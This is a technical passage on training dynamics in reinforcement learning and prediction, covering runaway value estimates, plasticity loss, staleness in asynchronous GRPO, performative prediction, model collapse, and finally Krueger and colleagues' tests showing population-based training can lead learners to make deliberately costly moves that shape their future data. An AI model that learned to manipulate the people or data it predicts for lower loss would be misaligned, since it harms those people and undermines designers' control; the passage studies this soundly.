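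Nikishin and colleagues describe the problem as overfitting. Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues repeated the test on a simpler task in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (2024) and found that value estimates had grown enormously, even for actions in the data. Ordinary overfitting would have produced accurate estimates for those actions. The learners could often recover, but only after a long time. Scaling the features in the network's last hidden layer to a length of 1 prevented the estimates from growing so large, and learning started immediately after the extra updates.

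These results make runaway values a better explanation than overfitting in at least some cases. They also suggest trying normalisation before resets, because resets throw away what the network has learned. Across a standard set of control tasks, normalisation with eight updates per step did about as well as resets with 32. But Hussing and colleagues found failures that normalisation alone didn't fix.

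### Losing the ability to learn

*Plasticity* is a network's ability to learn from new data. Losing it is different from forgetting, which means doing worse on old data. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long series of equally difficult tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of image apart. The networks got up to 88% of test images right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did at best slightly better than a simple linear model.

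The same can happen in reinforcement learning even when the environment doesn't change, because the data changes with the policy. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated ant to walk with PPO, a widely used algorithm. Its performance improved for about three million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million steps it was failing in every episode. This result is harder to interpret than those of the image tests, because a learner that walks badly also collects worse data.

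The best remedy in these experiments was *continual backpropagation*, which repeatedly gives a small fraction of little-used units new random weights. In the ant task, the researchers combined it with a slight penalty on large weights. A stronger penalty also preserved plasticity, but made the weights so small that the ant couldn't commit to good behaviour.

*AltNet* (2025) says that the precise cause of plasticity loss is still unknown. *SingularClip* (2026) describes several possible mechanisms. Some units become *dormant*: they respond to almost no inputs and therefore stop learning. Weights also tend to grow during training, so an update of the same size changes the network proportionally less.

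Unstable value estimates can do more damage than gradual plasticity loss. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, found this in the hardest settings when they added noise to three simulated control tasks. Resets helped on the two harder tasks, and their overall advantage grew as observations became noisier. However, resets combined with normalisation did worse than resets alone at every level of observation noise.

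Language models can lose plasticity too. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each per cycle. After each cycle, they tested how quickly a copy could learn Vietnamese. Models with 5 and 12 million parameters got worse at this after the first cycle, but one with 83 million did so only after the seventh, when it had trained on 280 billion tokens. The largest model had 314 million parameters, so the results are weak evidence of how soon this would affect models thousands of times larger.

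*When RL Fails after SFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models often gain little from reinforcement learning after too much supervised fine-tuning, and attributes this to lost plasticity. The fine-tuned models were also overconfident, which could explain some of the effect, because GRPO learns little when a model's answers are nearly all alike.

### A policy that changes with every update

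A single update can change a policy far more than practitioners expect. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found that one update of DQN changes the greedy action in about 10% of states. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates such a change would take, the median guess was 1,000. In *Pong*, each update still changed the greedy action in about 5% of states after performance had stopped improving, which means that many of these changes don't improve the policy.

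Churn persisted when Schaul and colleagues fixed the data or replaced bootstrapped targets with observed rewards, but it fell sharply when they replaced the deep network with a linear model. This supports the explanation for the tandem effect, because a network whose chosen action changes in so many states after an update on 32 records is generalising from very little. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) argues that changes in values and changes in the policy reinforce each other. Reducing both with the paper's method improved learning in a range of tasks.

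But churn also provides exploration. In many games, Double DQN learned well without any random actions after a short initial phase. When it also chose its actions with the slowly changing target network, its performance often collapsed. Schaul and colleagues found that the network choosing the actions could be up to about 1,000 updates old before most of the benefit was lost. A designer can therefore remove much of the churn from a learner's behaviour without losing the exploration.

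### Rollouts from a slightly different language model

GRPO compares whole answers and doesn't bootstrap, so it avoids runaway value estimates, but it still has to deal with old data. A *rollout* here is a complete answer sampled from the model. Some rollouts take much longer to generate than others, and a synchronous system waits for the slowest in each batch. An asynchronous system keeps training in the meantime, so the model has changed by the time it learns from a rollout. A rollout's *staleness* is the number of updates made between sampling it and training on it.

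The probabilities can differ even when the weights are the same, because most systems generate answers with a fast inference engine and train with separate software that rounds numbers differently. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) finds that the average difference in a token's probability is small but the largest can reach 1.0, meaning that one program assigns the token a probability of 1 and the other assigns it 0.

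*Importance ratios* correct for both differences in the same way as propensity weighting. Let μ be the distribution that produced the answers and π the current model's distribution. For any quantity f(y) that depends on the answer y,

E_π[f(y)] = Σ π(y) f(y) = Σ μ(y) · [π(y)/μ(y)] · f(y) = E_μ[w(y) f(y)],

where w(y) = π(y)/μ(y). The overlap requirement for propensity weighting applies here too. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so

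w(y) = ∏ₜ π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / μ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where x is the problem.

Small differences per token compound over a long answer. If every token has a ratio of 1.01, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a weight of about 21,000. In practice, some ratios are above 1 and others below, so they partly cancel. Suppose the logarithms of the ratios vary independently and are roughly normal. With a standard deviation of 0.01 per token, the effective sample size for answers of 1,000 tokens is about 90% of the actual number of answers. With 0.05 it is about 8%, and with 0.1 it is less than 0.01%.

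GRPO therefore usually weights each token by its own ratio. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits this ratio into two parts,

(trainer, new weights / trainer, old weights) × (trainer, old weights / inference engine, old weights).

The first part measures the effect of the updates, and the second measures the mismatch between the programs. Token ratios correct for changes in how likely the model is to choose the next token, but not for changes in how often the text before it occurs. For example, if the old model used algebra in half its answers and the current one would use it in 80%, still only half of the answers in the data use algebra.

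### Clipping and truncation

If ρ is a token's ratio and A is its advantage, GRPO maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where "clip" moves a ratio outside the range to the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, this gives the 20% limit on reinforcing tokens in correct answers. But with an advantage of −1 and a ratio of 5, the objective is the smaller of −5 and −1.2. Clipping therefore leaves a very large weight in place when the answer is bad.

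*Truncation* replaces a weight w with min(w, C). Suppose the trainer gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the inference engine gives it 0.1. With C = 2, the token's weight is 2 instead of 5. This limits the noise but biases the update, because the token's average weight in it is now 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 instead of 0.5.

Removing a mismatch is better than correcting for it. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two remedies for numerical differences, calculations that don't depend on batch size and 16-bit floating-point training. Another source of error is *top-p sampling*, which draws only from the most likely tokens. If those tokens have a combined probability of 90%, a token whose original probability was 45% is selected 50% of the time, so the engine should report 50%.

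The right correction also depends on the cause. In the same paper, a method designed for numerical differences worked best by itself when the inference engine used low-precision weights. When the engine received new weights only every 64 steps, the method fell behind unless it also used importance ratios.

### How much staleness is tolerable

The safe number of updates depends on the learning rate, because a larger rate moves the model further with each update. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied the learning rate η and the number of updates S between refreshes of the model that writes the answers. They used GRPO without extra corrections on Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The table shows the number of updates before training collapsed.

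| Updates between refreshes | η = 10⁻⁶ | η = 5 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 2 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Runs were stable when the time between refreshes multiplied by the learning rate (S × η) was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, and collapsed when it was at least 3.2 × 10⁻⁶. Doubling the time between refreshes therefore means roughly halving the learning rate to keep training stable. Among unstable runs, a lower learning rate only delayed the collapse. Some of these runs improved at first, so a short test can make an unstable setting look safe. Most settings were run only once. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model took twice as long to collapse at the same learning rates, so the thresholds need to be measured again for each model.

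Corrections can extend the limit. *GAC* (2026) controls how closely the directions of successive updates match. At a staleness of 16, it reached 53.7% accuracy on an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 53.8% for synchronous training and about 49–50% for other corrections. At a staleness of 32, uncorrected GRPO collapsed, but GAC remained stable.

Staleness can also slow learning without causing a collapse. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, capped staleness at different levels and found that higher caps slowed early progress, most clearly with a cap of eight updates. They distinguish staleness that builds up while the model writes an answer from staleness that builds up while the finished answer waits for the trainer. Suppose versions 100 to 103 of the model each write a quarter of an answer, and the trainer uses it at version 108. The answer's average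 staleness is 6.5 updates, 1.5 from writing and 5 from waiting.

Discarding the oldest answers can bias training towards easy problems, because hard problems take longer to answer. Li and colleagues therefore discard answers only when too many are waiting, and reduce the penalty for slow writing when the model's probabilities have hardly changed. Their method matched the accuracy of synchronous training with 47.1% less GPU time.

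*DORA* (2026) shows how problem difficulty can distort comparisons between fresh and older answers. Fresh answers were correct 58.9% of the time and answers one version old 55.6%, but the gap disappeared among problems of similar difficulty. The paper concludes that limited staleness causes almost no loss of quality. But comparing answers doesn't show whether training on the older ones produces an equally good model.

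### What to monitor

Average reward often reveals these problems too late, so it helps to track their causes as well.

| Quantity | How to measure it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Value estimates | compare them with the rewards that followed | estimates rise while rewards don't |
| Policy churn | share of a fixed set of states in which the greedy action changes after an update | a sudden rise, or high churn with falling reward |
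| Plasticity | train a copy briefly on a new task, then discard it | later copies learn less than earlier ones |
| Dormant units and weight size | share of units that are almost never active; overall size of the weights | both keep growing |
| Staleness | updates since each token was written, with waiting time separate | waiting time keeps growing |
| Ratio drift | average size of ln(π/μ) per token, and the largest value | a steady rise, or a few extreme tokens |
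| Gradient alignment | cosine of the angle between successive gradients | a rise after a long period near zero |

The maximum reward and the discount factor γ limit how high a true value can be. If rewards never exceed 1 and γ = 0.99, no true value can exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so any higher estimate is wrong. To measure plasticity, Bordne and Biedenkapp add random offsets to a network's current outputs, train a copy of the network to match the results for a fixed number of steps, and calculate the share of the error that the copy removes. If a copy made early in the network's training reduces the error from 0.5 to 0.1, but a later copy reduces it only from 0.5 to 0.3, measured plasticity has dropped from 0.8 to 0.4.

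Gradient alignment is a weaker check. Song and colleagues found that, near the stability limit, it rose only around the time of the collapse, and that some healthy runs also had high alignment early on.

When ratios drift in a language-model run, the designer can load the same weights into both programs and compare their probabilities before any update. Any difference must come from the software or the way it reports probabilities. If the ratios start close to 1 and drift only during training, staleness is the likely cause, and the designer should refresh the weights more often or lower the learning rate.

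## Retraining a model that changes the population it predicts

If a model's predictions affect the people it predicts, even fresh data go out of date, because deploying the retrained model changes those people again.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two hospital examples of what researchers call *performative* predictions. A prediction that a patient will soon be back in hospital can be self-negating, because it can trigger extra care that keeps the patient at home. A prediction that a patient will die can be self-fulfilling, because it can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment.

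### The distribution map

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, describe a model's influence by a *distribution map*, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. In ordinary supervised learning, D(θ) is the same for every θ. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on a data point z, its *performative risk* is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

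PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower loss on the data that this model produces. Retraining replaces the current model θₜ with

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ),

so a stable model is one that retraining leaves unchanged.

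*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives the example of a video site that predicts how long visitors will watch each video and gives more prominence to videos with high predictions. Suppose visitors watch a video for an average of 10 + 0.5θ minutes when the site predicts θ minutes. Under squared loss, retraining sets the prediction to the average watch time in the latest data. Starting from θ = 0, repeated retraining gives 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 and so on towards 20, where the prediction matches the average watch time it produces. If the average is 10 + 1.2θ instead, retraining gives 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 and so on, and the predictions grow without limit.

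### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if three numbers are in the right proportion:

- The *sensitivity* ε limits how much the data respond to the model. Turning D(θ) into D(θ′) requires moving the data points by an average of at most ε‖θ − θ′‖.
- The *smoothness* β limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes when a data point or the parameters move.
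- The *strong convexity* γ is the least rate at which the gradient grows as the parameters move away from the minimum.

Let G(θ) be the model retrained on the data produced by θ. The proof compares two deployed models, θ and θ′, in three main steps.

1. On the data from θ′, the average gradient at G(θ′) is zero, because G(θ′) minimises the loss there.
2. The data from θ differ from those by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖, so on them the average gradient at G(θ′) is at most βε‖θ − θ′‖.
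3. The same gradient is at least γ‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖, because it is zero at G(θ) and grows at a rate of at least γ.

Combining the last two steps gives

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) · ‖θ − θ′‖.

If ε is below γ/β, each round of retraining shrinks the distance between any two models by a fixed factor, so all starting points lead to the same stable model. For squared loss on the video site, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.5, so the distance to the stable model halves every round. After ten rounds, a model that started 20 minutes away is about 0.02 minutes away.

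Retraining can fail to converge if any of these conditions is not met. Suppose the loss is yθ, which is convex but not strongly convex, θ must lie between −1 and 1, and the outcome y is 0.1 times the current model's θ. If the current θ is 1, y is positive and retraining picks −1. That makes y negative, so the next retraining picks 1 again. The model alternates between the two values forever, even though it only weakly influences the data. Adding a penalty of 0.25θ² to the loss makes retraining converge, because each new θ is then a fifth the size of the last.

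Neural networks violate the strong convexity assumption because their loss is not convex in the weights. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, avoid this problem by assuming that people respond to a model's predictions rather than its weights. Squared loss is strongly convex in the predictions, which is enough for retraining to settle near a stable classifier if the response is weak. The proof assumes that deployment never eliminates any kind of data point, as it would if a news site drove away all its moderate readers. It also assumes that each round of training finds the network with the lowest loss.

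### Stable predictions can be bad ones

On the video site, the stable prediction of 20 is also the optimal one, but the two often differ. Suppose that an outcome always has a mean of 0, while its standard deviation is 1 − 0.5θ, where θ is the prediction. Retraining settles on the mean, θ = 0, for a risk of 1. The performative risk is

PR(θ) = (1 − 0.5θ)² + θ²,

which is lowest at θ = 0.4, where it is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8. Predicting wrongly makes the population easier to predict, and this more than makes up for the error. Retraining never discovers the gain, because it treats the latest data as fixed.

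A model can have a lower expected loss without leaving people better off. Perdomo and colleagues describe a biased coin whose bias depends on the prediction, and the same formula could apply to a bank that charges high-risk customers more interest. Suppose the bank predicts that high-risk customers default with probability 0.5 + θ and low-risk ones with probability 0.5 − θ, while the true probabilities are 0.7 + 0.2θ and 0.3 − 0.2θ. The stable model has θ = 0.25 and predicts 75% and 25%, which match the true rates. The optimal model has θ = 1/3 and predicts 83% and 17%, while the true rates are 77% and 23%. It pushes more of the high-risk customers into default than the stable model does, but its squared error is slightly lower, 0.183 instead of 0.188, because exaggerating the differences between customers makes their behaviour less uncertain.

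Perdomo and colleagues showed that stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how fast the loss changes as a data point moves. This is reassuring only when L is small. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, constructed a case in which retraining converges to the worst possible model. The outcome is z = εθ and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ², so

PR(θ) = (γ/2 − εβ) · θ².

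With β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, the risk is −0.25θ², which is highest at θ = 0. Retraining multiplies θ by 0.75 each round, so it converges to this worst point. If θ can range from −10 to 10 and the site starts at θ = 10, which is optimal, its risk is −25. On the data that this model produces, θ = 7.5 has a lower loss of −28.1, but deploying it changes the data and the risk rises to −14.1. Each round of retraining lowers the loss on the old data but raises the risk after deployment. The bound on the distance between stable and optimal models is 15, although no model is more than 10 from the stable one.

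In this example, the problem arises when ε exceeds γ/(2β), half the value at which retraining stops converging. Miller and colleagues proved that the performative risk is convex when ε is below γ/(2β), provided the distribution map meets a condition called mixture dominance. A designer can then find the optimum by making small changes that lower the risk. Between the two thresholds, retraining converges, but this is weak evidence that the final model is good.

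Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a learner can always efficiently find *calibrated* predictions, however people respond to them. Calibrated means that events with a predicted probability of 70% happen 70% of the time. But such predictions can also have the highest possible performative risk. Suppose a bank run is certain if its forecast probability is above 50%, impossible if the forecast is below 50%, and has a 50% chance of happening if the forecast is exactly 50%. Forecasting 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives depositors no information about whether a run will happen. Forecasts of 0% and 100% would both always be right, but depositors would prefer 0% because it prevents the run.

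### When no single model is stable

Many organisations act on a prediction only when it crosses a cutoff, so a small change in the model can have a large effect. Suppose a hospital gives extra care to a group of patients if their predicted risk of readmission is above 30%. The care lowers their readmission rate from 40% to 20%. A model trained on data from a period without the care predicts 40%, so the patients get the care and 20% return. The retrained model predicts 20%, so the care stops and 40% return. If the hospital keeps retraining on only the latest data, the model alternates between these two predictions indefinitely. No prediction is stable, because none matches the readmission rate it leads to.

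In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) cite evidence of such a jump in Wisconsin's public schools, where students just below a cutoff for help were much more likely to graduate than those above it. They also note that finding a stable model is computationally hard in general once ε exceeds γ/β, even when people respond smoothly and such a model exists.

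Their solution is to choose at random among several models. A mixture of models is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. They prove that the models produced by any *no-regret* algorithm form such a mixture, with an error equal to the algorithm's regret divided by the number of rounds. Regret is the algorithm's total loss minus that of the best fixed model on the same data. The proof makes no assumption about how people respond. For squared loss, retraining on all the data so far, instead of only the latest, is a no-regret algorithm. In the hospital, with equal numbers of patients each round, this method predicts 40%, 30%, 33%, 30%, 32% and so on. The predictions approach 30%, which is also the average readmission rate.

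The mixture is stable and solves the forecasting problem, but the hospital gives extra care in only half of the rounds. Giving it in every round would cut readmissions to 20%. It would be better to predict each patient's risk with and without extra care, and give the care to the patients who would benefit most. This requires data on similar patients who did and did not receive it.

Deploying many models is also slow and expensive if each one has to run long enough for people to react. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) gives an algorithm that finds a stable mixture with fewer deployments when the loss is convex, again for any distribution map.

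### Strong feedback and changes from outside

Hardt argues that retraining can work even when a model's influence is strong, as long as outcomes also depend on something the model doesn't affect, such as a video's quality. Suppose that the average watch time is q + bθ, where q reflects quality and b measures the feedback. Adding a penalty of δθ² to the squared loss gives

θₜ₊₁ = (q + bθₜ) / (1 + δ),

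which converges whenever b lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. With q = 10, b = 1.2 and δ = 0.5, the predictions settle at 33.3 instead of growing without limit. They are far from accurate, because at that point visitors watch for 50 minutes on average. But a video with half the quality gets half the prediction, so the ranking is right.

This result requires feedback to be equally strong for every video. Suppose video A has a quality of 10 and feedback of 0.5, while B has a quality of 8 and feedback of 0.9, perhaps because B has a striking thumbnail that works well at the top of the page. Without a penalty, retraining predicts 20 minutes for A and 80 for B. Hardt gives the general formula for this case and notes that the stable predictions may no longer be proportional to quality. He concludes that retraining will eventually settle on item quality even if clicks are 90% display ranking and 10%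 quality, but this is too optimistic for a site where prominence helps some items more than others. The proof also requires every kind of video to stay in the data, so it doesn't cover a greedy site that stops showing some of them.

Data that the model doesn't affect can help retraining converge. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) studies the case where a share α of the data comes from a distribution that the model doesn't affect. The contraction factor then falls from εβ/γ to (1 − α)εβ/γ. If the original factor is 1.2, retraining may diverge, but when a quarter of the data is unaffected by the model, the factor is 0.9 and retraining converges.

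However, the outside distribution may also keep changing, which moves the stable point. Lee and Zrnic prove that the extra loss from retraining grows with the total distance the stable point moves. Suppose that watch times on the video site with feedback of 0.5 also rise by one minute per round for unrelated reasons. The model's predictions will eventually be two minutes too low in every round, compared with one minute without feedback.

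### Measuring the effect of deployment

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) classifies problems by how much the designer knows about the distribution map. Usually the designer knows little about the map and has to estimate it.

Hardt shows that if feedback is constant, three successive models are enough to find the stable prediction. If they predict 10, 15 and 17.5 minutes, the second change is half the first, so b is 0.5 and the site can go straight to the stable prediction of 20. But this method counts every change as an effect of the model. If watch times rise by one minute for an unrelated reason before the last round, the predictions are 10, 15 and 18.5. The site then estimates b as 0.7 and predicts 26.7, when the correct stable prediction is 22.

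*Randomised deployment* avoids this mistake. The site could predict 20 minutes for a random half of a set of similar videos and 22 for the rest, and display each video as prominently as it normally would for that prediction. If the second group gets one more minute of watch time on average, b is 0.5. If individual watch times have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, measuring that difference with a standard error of 0.25 minutes takes about 3,200 views per group. The comparison is misleading if viewers spend the extra minute by watching less of other videos on the same page, since raising every prediction would then have no effect. Randomising whole regions or groups of users reduces this problem but needs more data.

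In 2024, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues ran an experiment on internet search, using a browser extension that randomly rearranged participants' results and recorded their clicks. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) suggests using data from such experiments in future work, since its own theory covers only a simple family of responses.

Once the designer has some estimates, Miller and colleagues recommend fitting a model of the distribution map and choosing the θ with the lowest risk under it. In the example where the standard deviation is 1 − 0.5θ, deploying θ = 0 and θ = 0.2 would show standard deviations of 1 and 0.9. Fitting a straight line to these points gives the optimum of 0.4. This needs far fewer deployments than testing small changes in every direction, which becomes very slow for models with many parameters. But 0.4 lies outside the tested range, so the designer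 should deploy it on a small scale first to check that the line still fits there.

A control group can separate self-induced drift from outside drift. Suppose average watch time rises from 20 to 24 minutes in regions that get a new model and from 20 to 23 in randomly chosen regions that keep the old one. Outside drift then accounts for three minutes of the four-minute increase, and the new model accounts for one.

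Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, propose a detector for streams of data where no such comparison exists. *CheckerBoard* temporarily replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern:

1. Divide the range of one feature into bands, and predict class 1 in some bands and class 0 in the others.
2. Swap the two predictions after every 1,000 data points.
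3. Within each period, measure whether data points that received a correct prediction became more common, and do the same for those that received a wrong one.
4. Test whether the two sets of changes differ.

Outside drift is unlikely to reverse direction each time the pattern does, so a difference suggests that the predictions caused it. In simulations where correct predictions made similar data points rarer, CheckerBoard detected the effect in half of the runs at moderate strength and in all of them at ten times that strength. ADWIN, a standard drift detector, found self-induced drift more reliably than CheckerBoard in some tests, but standard detectors respond to outside drift in the same way, so they can't tell the two apart.

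Gower-Winter and colleagues describe the false alarm rate as low, but it reached 20% with the test's threshold set at 1%. The detector failed completely on credit card data in which only 0.17% of transactions belonged to the rarer class. All the feedback in these tests was artificial, because the researchers knew of no real dataset with confirmed performative drift. The method also requires deliberately wrong predictions, which rules it out for medical diagnosis and many other uses.

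### Recommender systems and predictive policing

Simulations of recommender systems often show harmful feedback. Chaney and colleagues found in 2018 that retraining on clicks influenced by earlier recommendations made simulated users' choices more alike without making the users better off. Such results depend on assumptions about how users behave, so they show that harmful feedback is possible but not how often it occurs.

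Experiments with real people confirm that displaying popularity affects what becomes popular. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) let 14,341 visitors to a website listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. They split some visitors into eight separate groups and showed them how often others in their group had downloaded each song. Successful songs did better in these groups than among visitors who saw no counts, and different groups had different hits. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. A recommender trained on one group's downloads would have learned partly which songs were good and partly which ones happened to get early downloads in that group.

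The evidence that recommendation changes people's underlying views is weaker. In 2023, Guess and colleagues reported an experiment with more than 20,000 users on each of Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. Replacing the usual ranked feed with a chronological one for three months reduced the time people spent on the platforms but had no significant effect on political polarisation. The experiment can't rule out slower effects, or effects that appear only when everyone's feed changes at once.

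Predictive policing has a selection problem even if patrols have no effect on crime, because police find more crime where they look for it. Ensign and colleagues (2018) modelled this with an urn that contains one ball for each recorded crime, coloured by district. The police draw a ball to decide which district to patrol, put it back, and add another of the same colour if they find a crime there. Suppose that a patrol finds a crime 6% of the time in district A and 5% of the time in B, and that each district starts with 50 records. With equal patrols, A would have about 55% of recorded crime. In the urn model, ignoring chance, A's share reaches 75% after about 49,000 records and continues towards 100%. If the system always patrolled the district with more records, it could get stuck on one district almost immediately, like the greedy news site.

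Weighting each crime that patrols find by the inverse of the probability that its district was patrolled (inverse propensity weighting) removes this bias, provided every district keeps some chance of a patrol. Crimes that victims report also depend less on where the police go.

Field evidence suggests that crime predictions can also partly negate themselves, by sending patrols that reduce crime. In a Los Angeles trial (Mohler et al., 2015), an algorithm chose patrol locations on some randomly selected days and crime analysts chose them on others. The algorithm's patrols were associated with an average fall in crime of 7.4%, while the analysts' patrols had no significant effect. Brantingham and colleagues (2018) found no significant difference in the ethnic mix of arrests between the two kinds of days. Some of these researchers had founded the company that sold the system, so independent replication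 would be valuable. The trial doesn't refute the urn model, because the algorithm relied on crimes such as burglary and car theft, which victims usually report. The urn model is more relevant to drug offences, which police mostly discover themselves.

### Models trained on their own output

The data available for training language models now includes text written by earlier models. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that repeatedly training models on their predecessors' output leads to *model collapse*. They fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a new dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Rare content disappeared first, and later generations produced increasingly strange text. Keeping 10% of the original data in each round greatly reduced the damage.

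Rare content disappears because each generation is trained on only a finite sample. Suppose one document in 1,000 is about a certain topic, and each model learns the exact frequencies in a training set of 1,000 documents. The first set has a 37% chance of missing the topic. If each later set comes entirely from the previous model, a lost topic can never return, and the chance that it has disappeared after ten generations is about 84%. If 100 of the 1,000 documents in each round are real, a lost topic has a 9.5% chance of returning each round.

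Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that collapse happens because each generation's data replace the previous generation's. When they kept the original data and added each model's output to them, performance no longer deteriorated in their tests on text, images and molecules. To see why, suppose each model estimates the mean of a population with a standard deviation of 1 and then generates 100 numbers around its estimate. The table shows the typical error after 100 generations.

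| Training data for each generation | Typical error of the mean |
|---|---|
| 100 numbers from the latest model | 1.00 |
| 90 from the latest model, 10 real | 0.23 |
| 100 real numbers, plus 100 from every model so far | 0.13 |

When new data replaces the old, every generation adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the variances add up without limit. When data accumulates, the new numbers are a shrinking share of the pool, so generation i adds an error with a standard deviation of only 0.1/i. The sum of 1/i² never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the standard deviation of the total error stays below 0.13.

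Accumulation preserves what the first model learned, including its mistakes. Hardt shows this by ignoring sampling error and tracking only the difference between the model's probabilities and the true ones. If the pool receives no new real data, this difference never shrinks. Suppose 10% of each round's new data are real. If the designer discards old data, the difference shrinks by 10% a round and halves in seven rounds. If the designer keeps everything, and the original pool was the same size as one round's additions, halving the difference takes about 1,500 rounds, because the pool still contains text from earlier models with the same mistakes.

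As of 2026, the theory supports a more limited warning than the word "collapse" suggests. Training only on the latest model's output is dangerous, but a steady supply of real data prevents runaway errors even if most of the text is synthetic. Hardt proves that the share of real data can shrink over time, as long as the shares add up to infinity. For example, a share of 1/t in round t is enough, but 1/t² isn't. His proof assumes unlimited data and perfect training in each round, so it doesn't show how much real text a model needs to retain rare topics. It also assumes that the designer can tell which text is real. A developer who wants to rely on these results should store the original data separately, label generated text when it is created, and test each new model on rare topics using human-written text.

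## Which changes to its own data a learner is rewarded for

A model never learns through ordinary retraining that a deliberately wrong prediction can reduce its later errors by making people easier to predict. The same model can learn this if it is trained in other ways, even if the designer doesn't change the loss or reward.

Krueger and colleagues distinguish three conditions. An incentive for some behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve the learner's measured performance. It is *revealed* if the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* if it wouldn't. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. Suppose a news recommender scores points for predicting clicks, and moderate readers are hard to predict. An incentive to drive them away is present. Training that scores only the current prediction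 can hide it, while training that compares accuracy over months may reveal it. Even then, the recommender may not pursue the incentive, because it may never learn which articles make moderates leave.

Hiding an incentive from a learner doesn't rule out the behaviour it would have encouraged, since moderates may still leave as an unintended side effect. Hiding the incentive also differs from rewarding the learner for keeping people as they are, which would penalise it for showing a reader an article that changed their mind with good evidence.

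### Two small tests

A learner may ignore an incentive only because the task is too hard, so good behaviour in a realistic setting proves little. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two tests so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals.

In the first test, the learner predicts two random numbers each round, and its loss is the sum of the squared errors. Both numbers average 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 in the next round. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Predicting 0 for both then gives an expected loss of 2 per round. Predicting just over 0.5 for the second number every round raises its expected error from 1 to about 1.25 but removes the error on the first, so the total falls to about 1.25. A learner fails the test if it predicts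 more than 0.5 for the second number.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. It receives these rewards:

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next one by 1. A learner that always cooperates gets 0 a round, and one that always defects gets −1/2. The designer sets the discount factor to zero, so the learner is supposed to maximize only the current reward, which means defecting. Cooperation counts as failure because it means the learner is giving up reward now to improve its future circumstances.

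With plain training, learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel. Every T steps, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. In large populations, learners trained this way often failed, although the loss and the rewards were the same as before. Failure was more likely when T was small, because selection happened more often.

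### How selection reveals the incentive

One cause is that selection works over a longer period than the learner does. Each learner updates on its current reward alone, but after ten rounds a steady cooperator is getting 0 and a steady defector −1/2, so selection copies the cooperator. Krueger and colleagues checked this by replacing population-based training with an outer algorithm that maximised the total reward over the last T steps. This algorithm also produced cooperation, but only when T was greater than 1.

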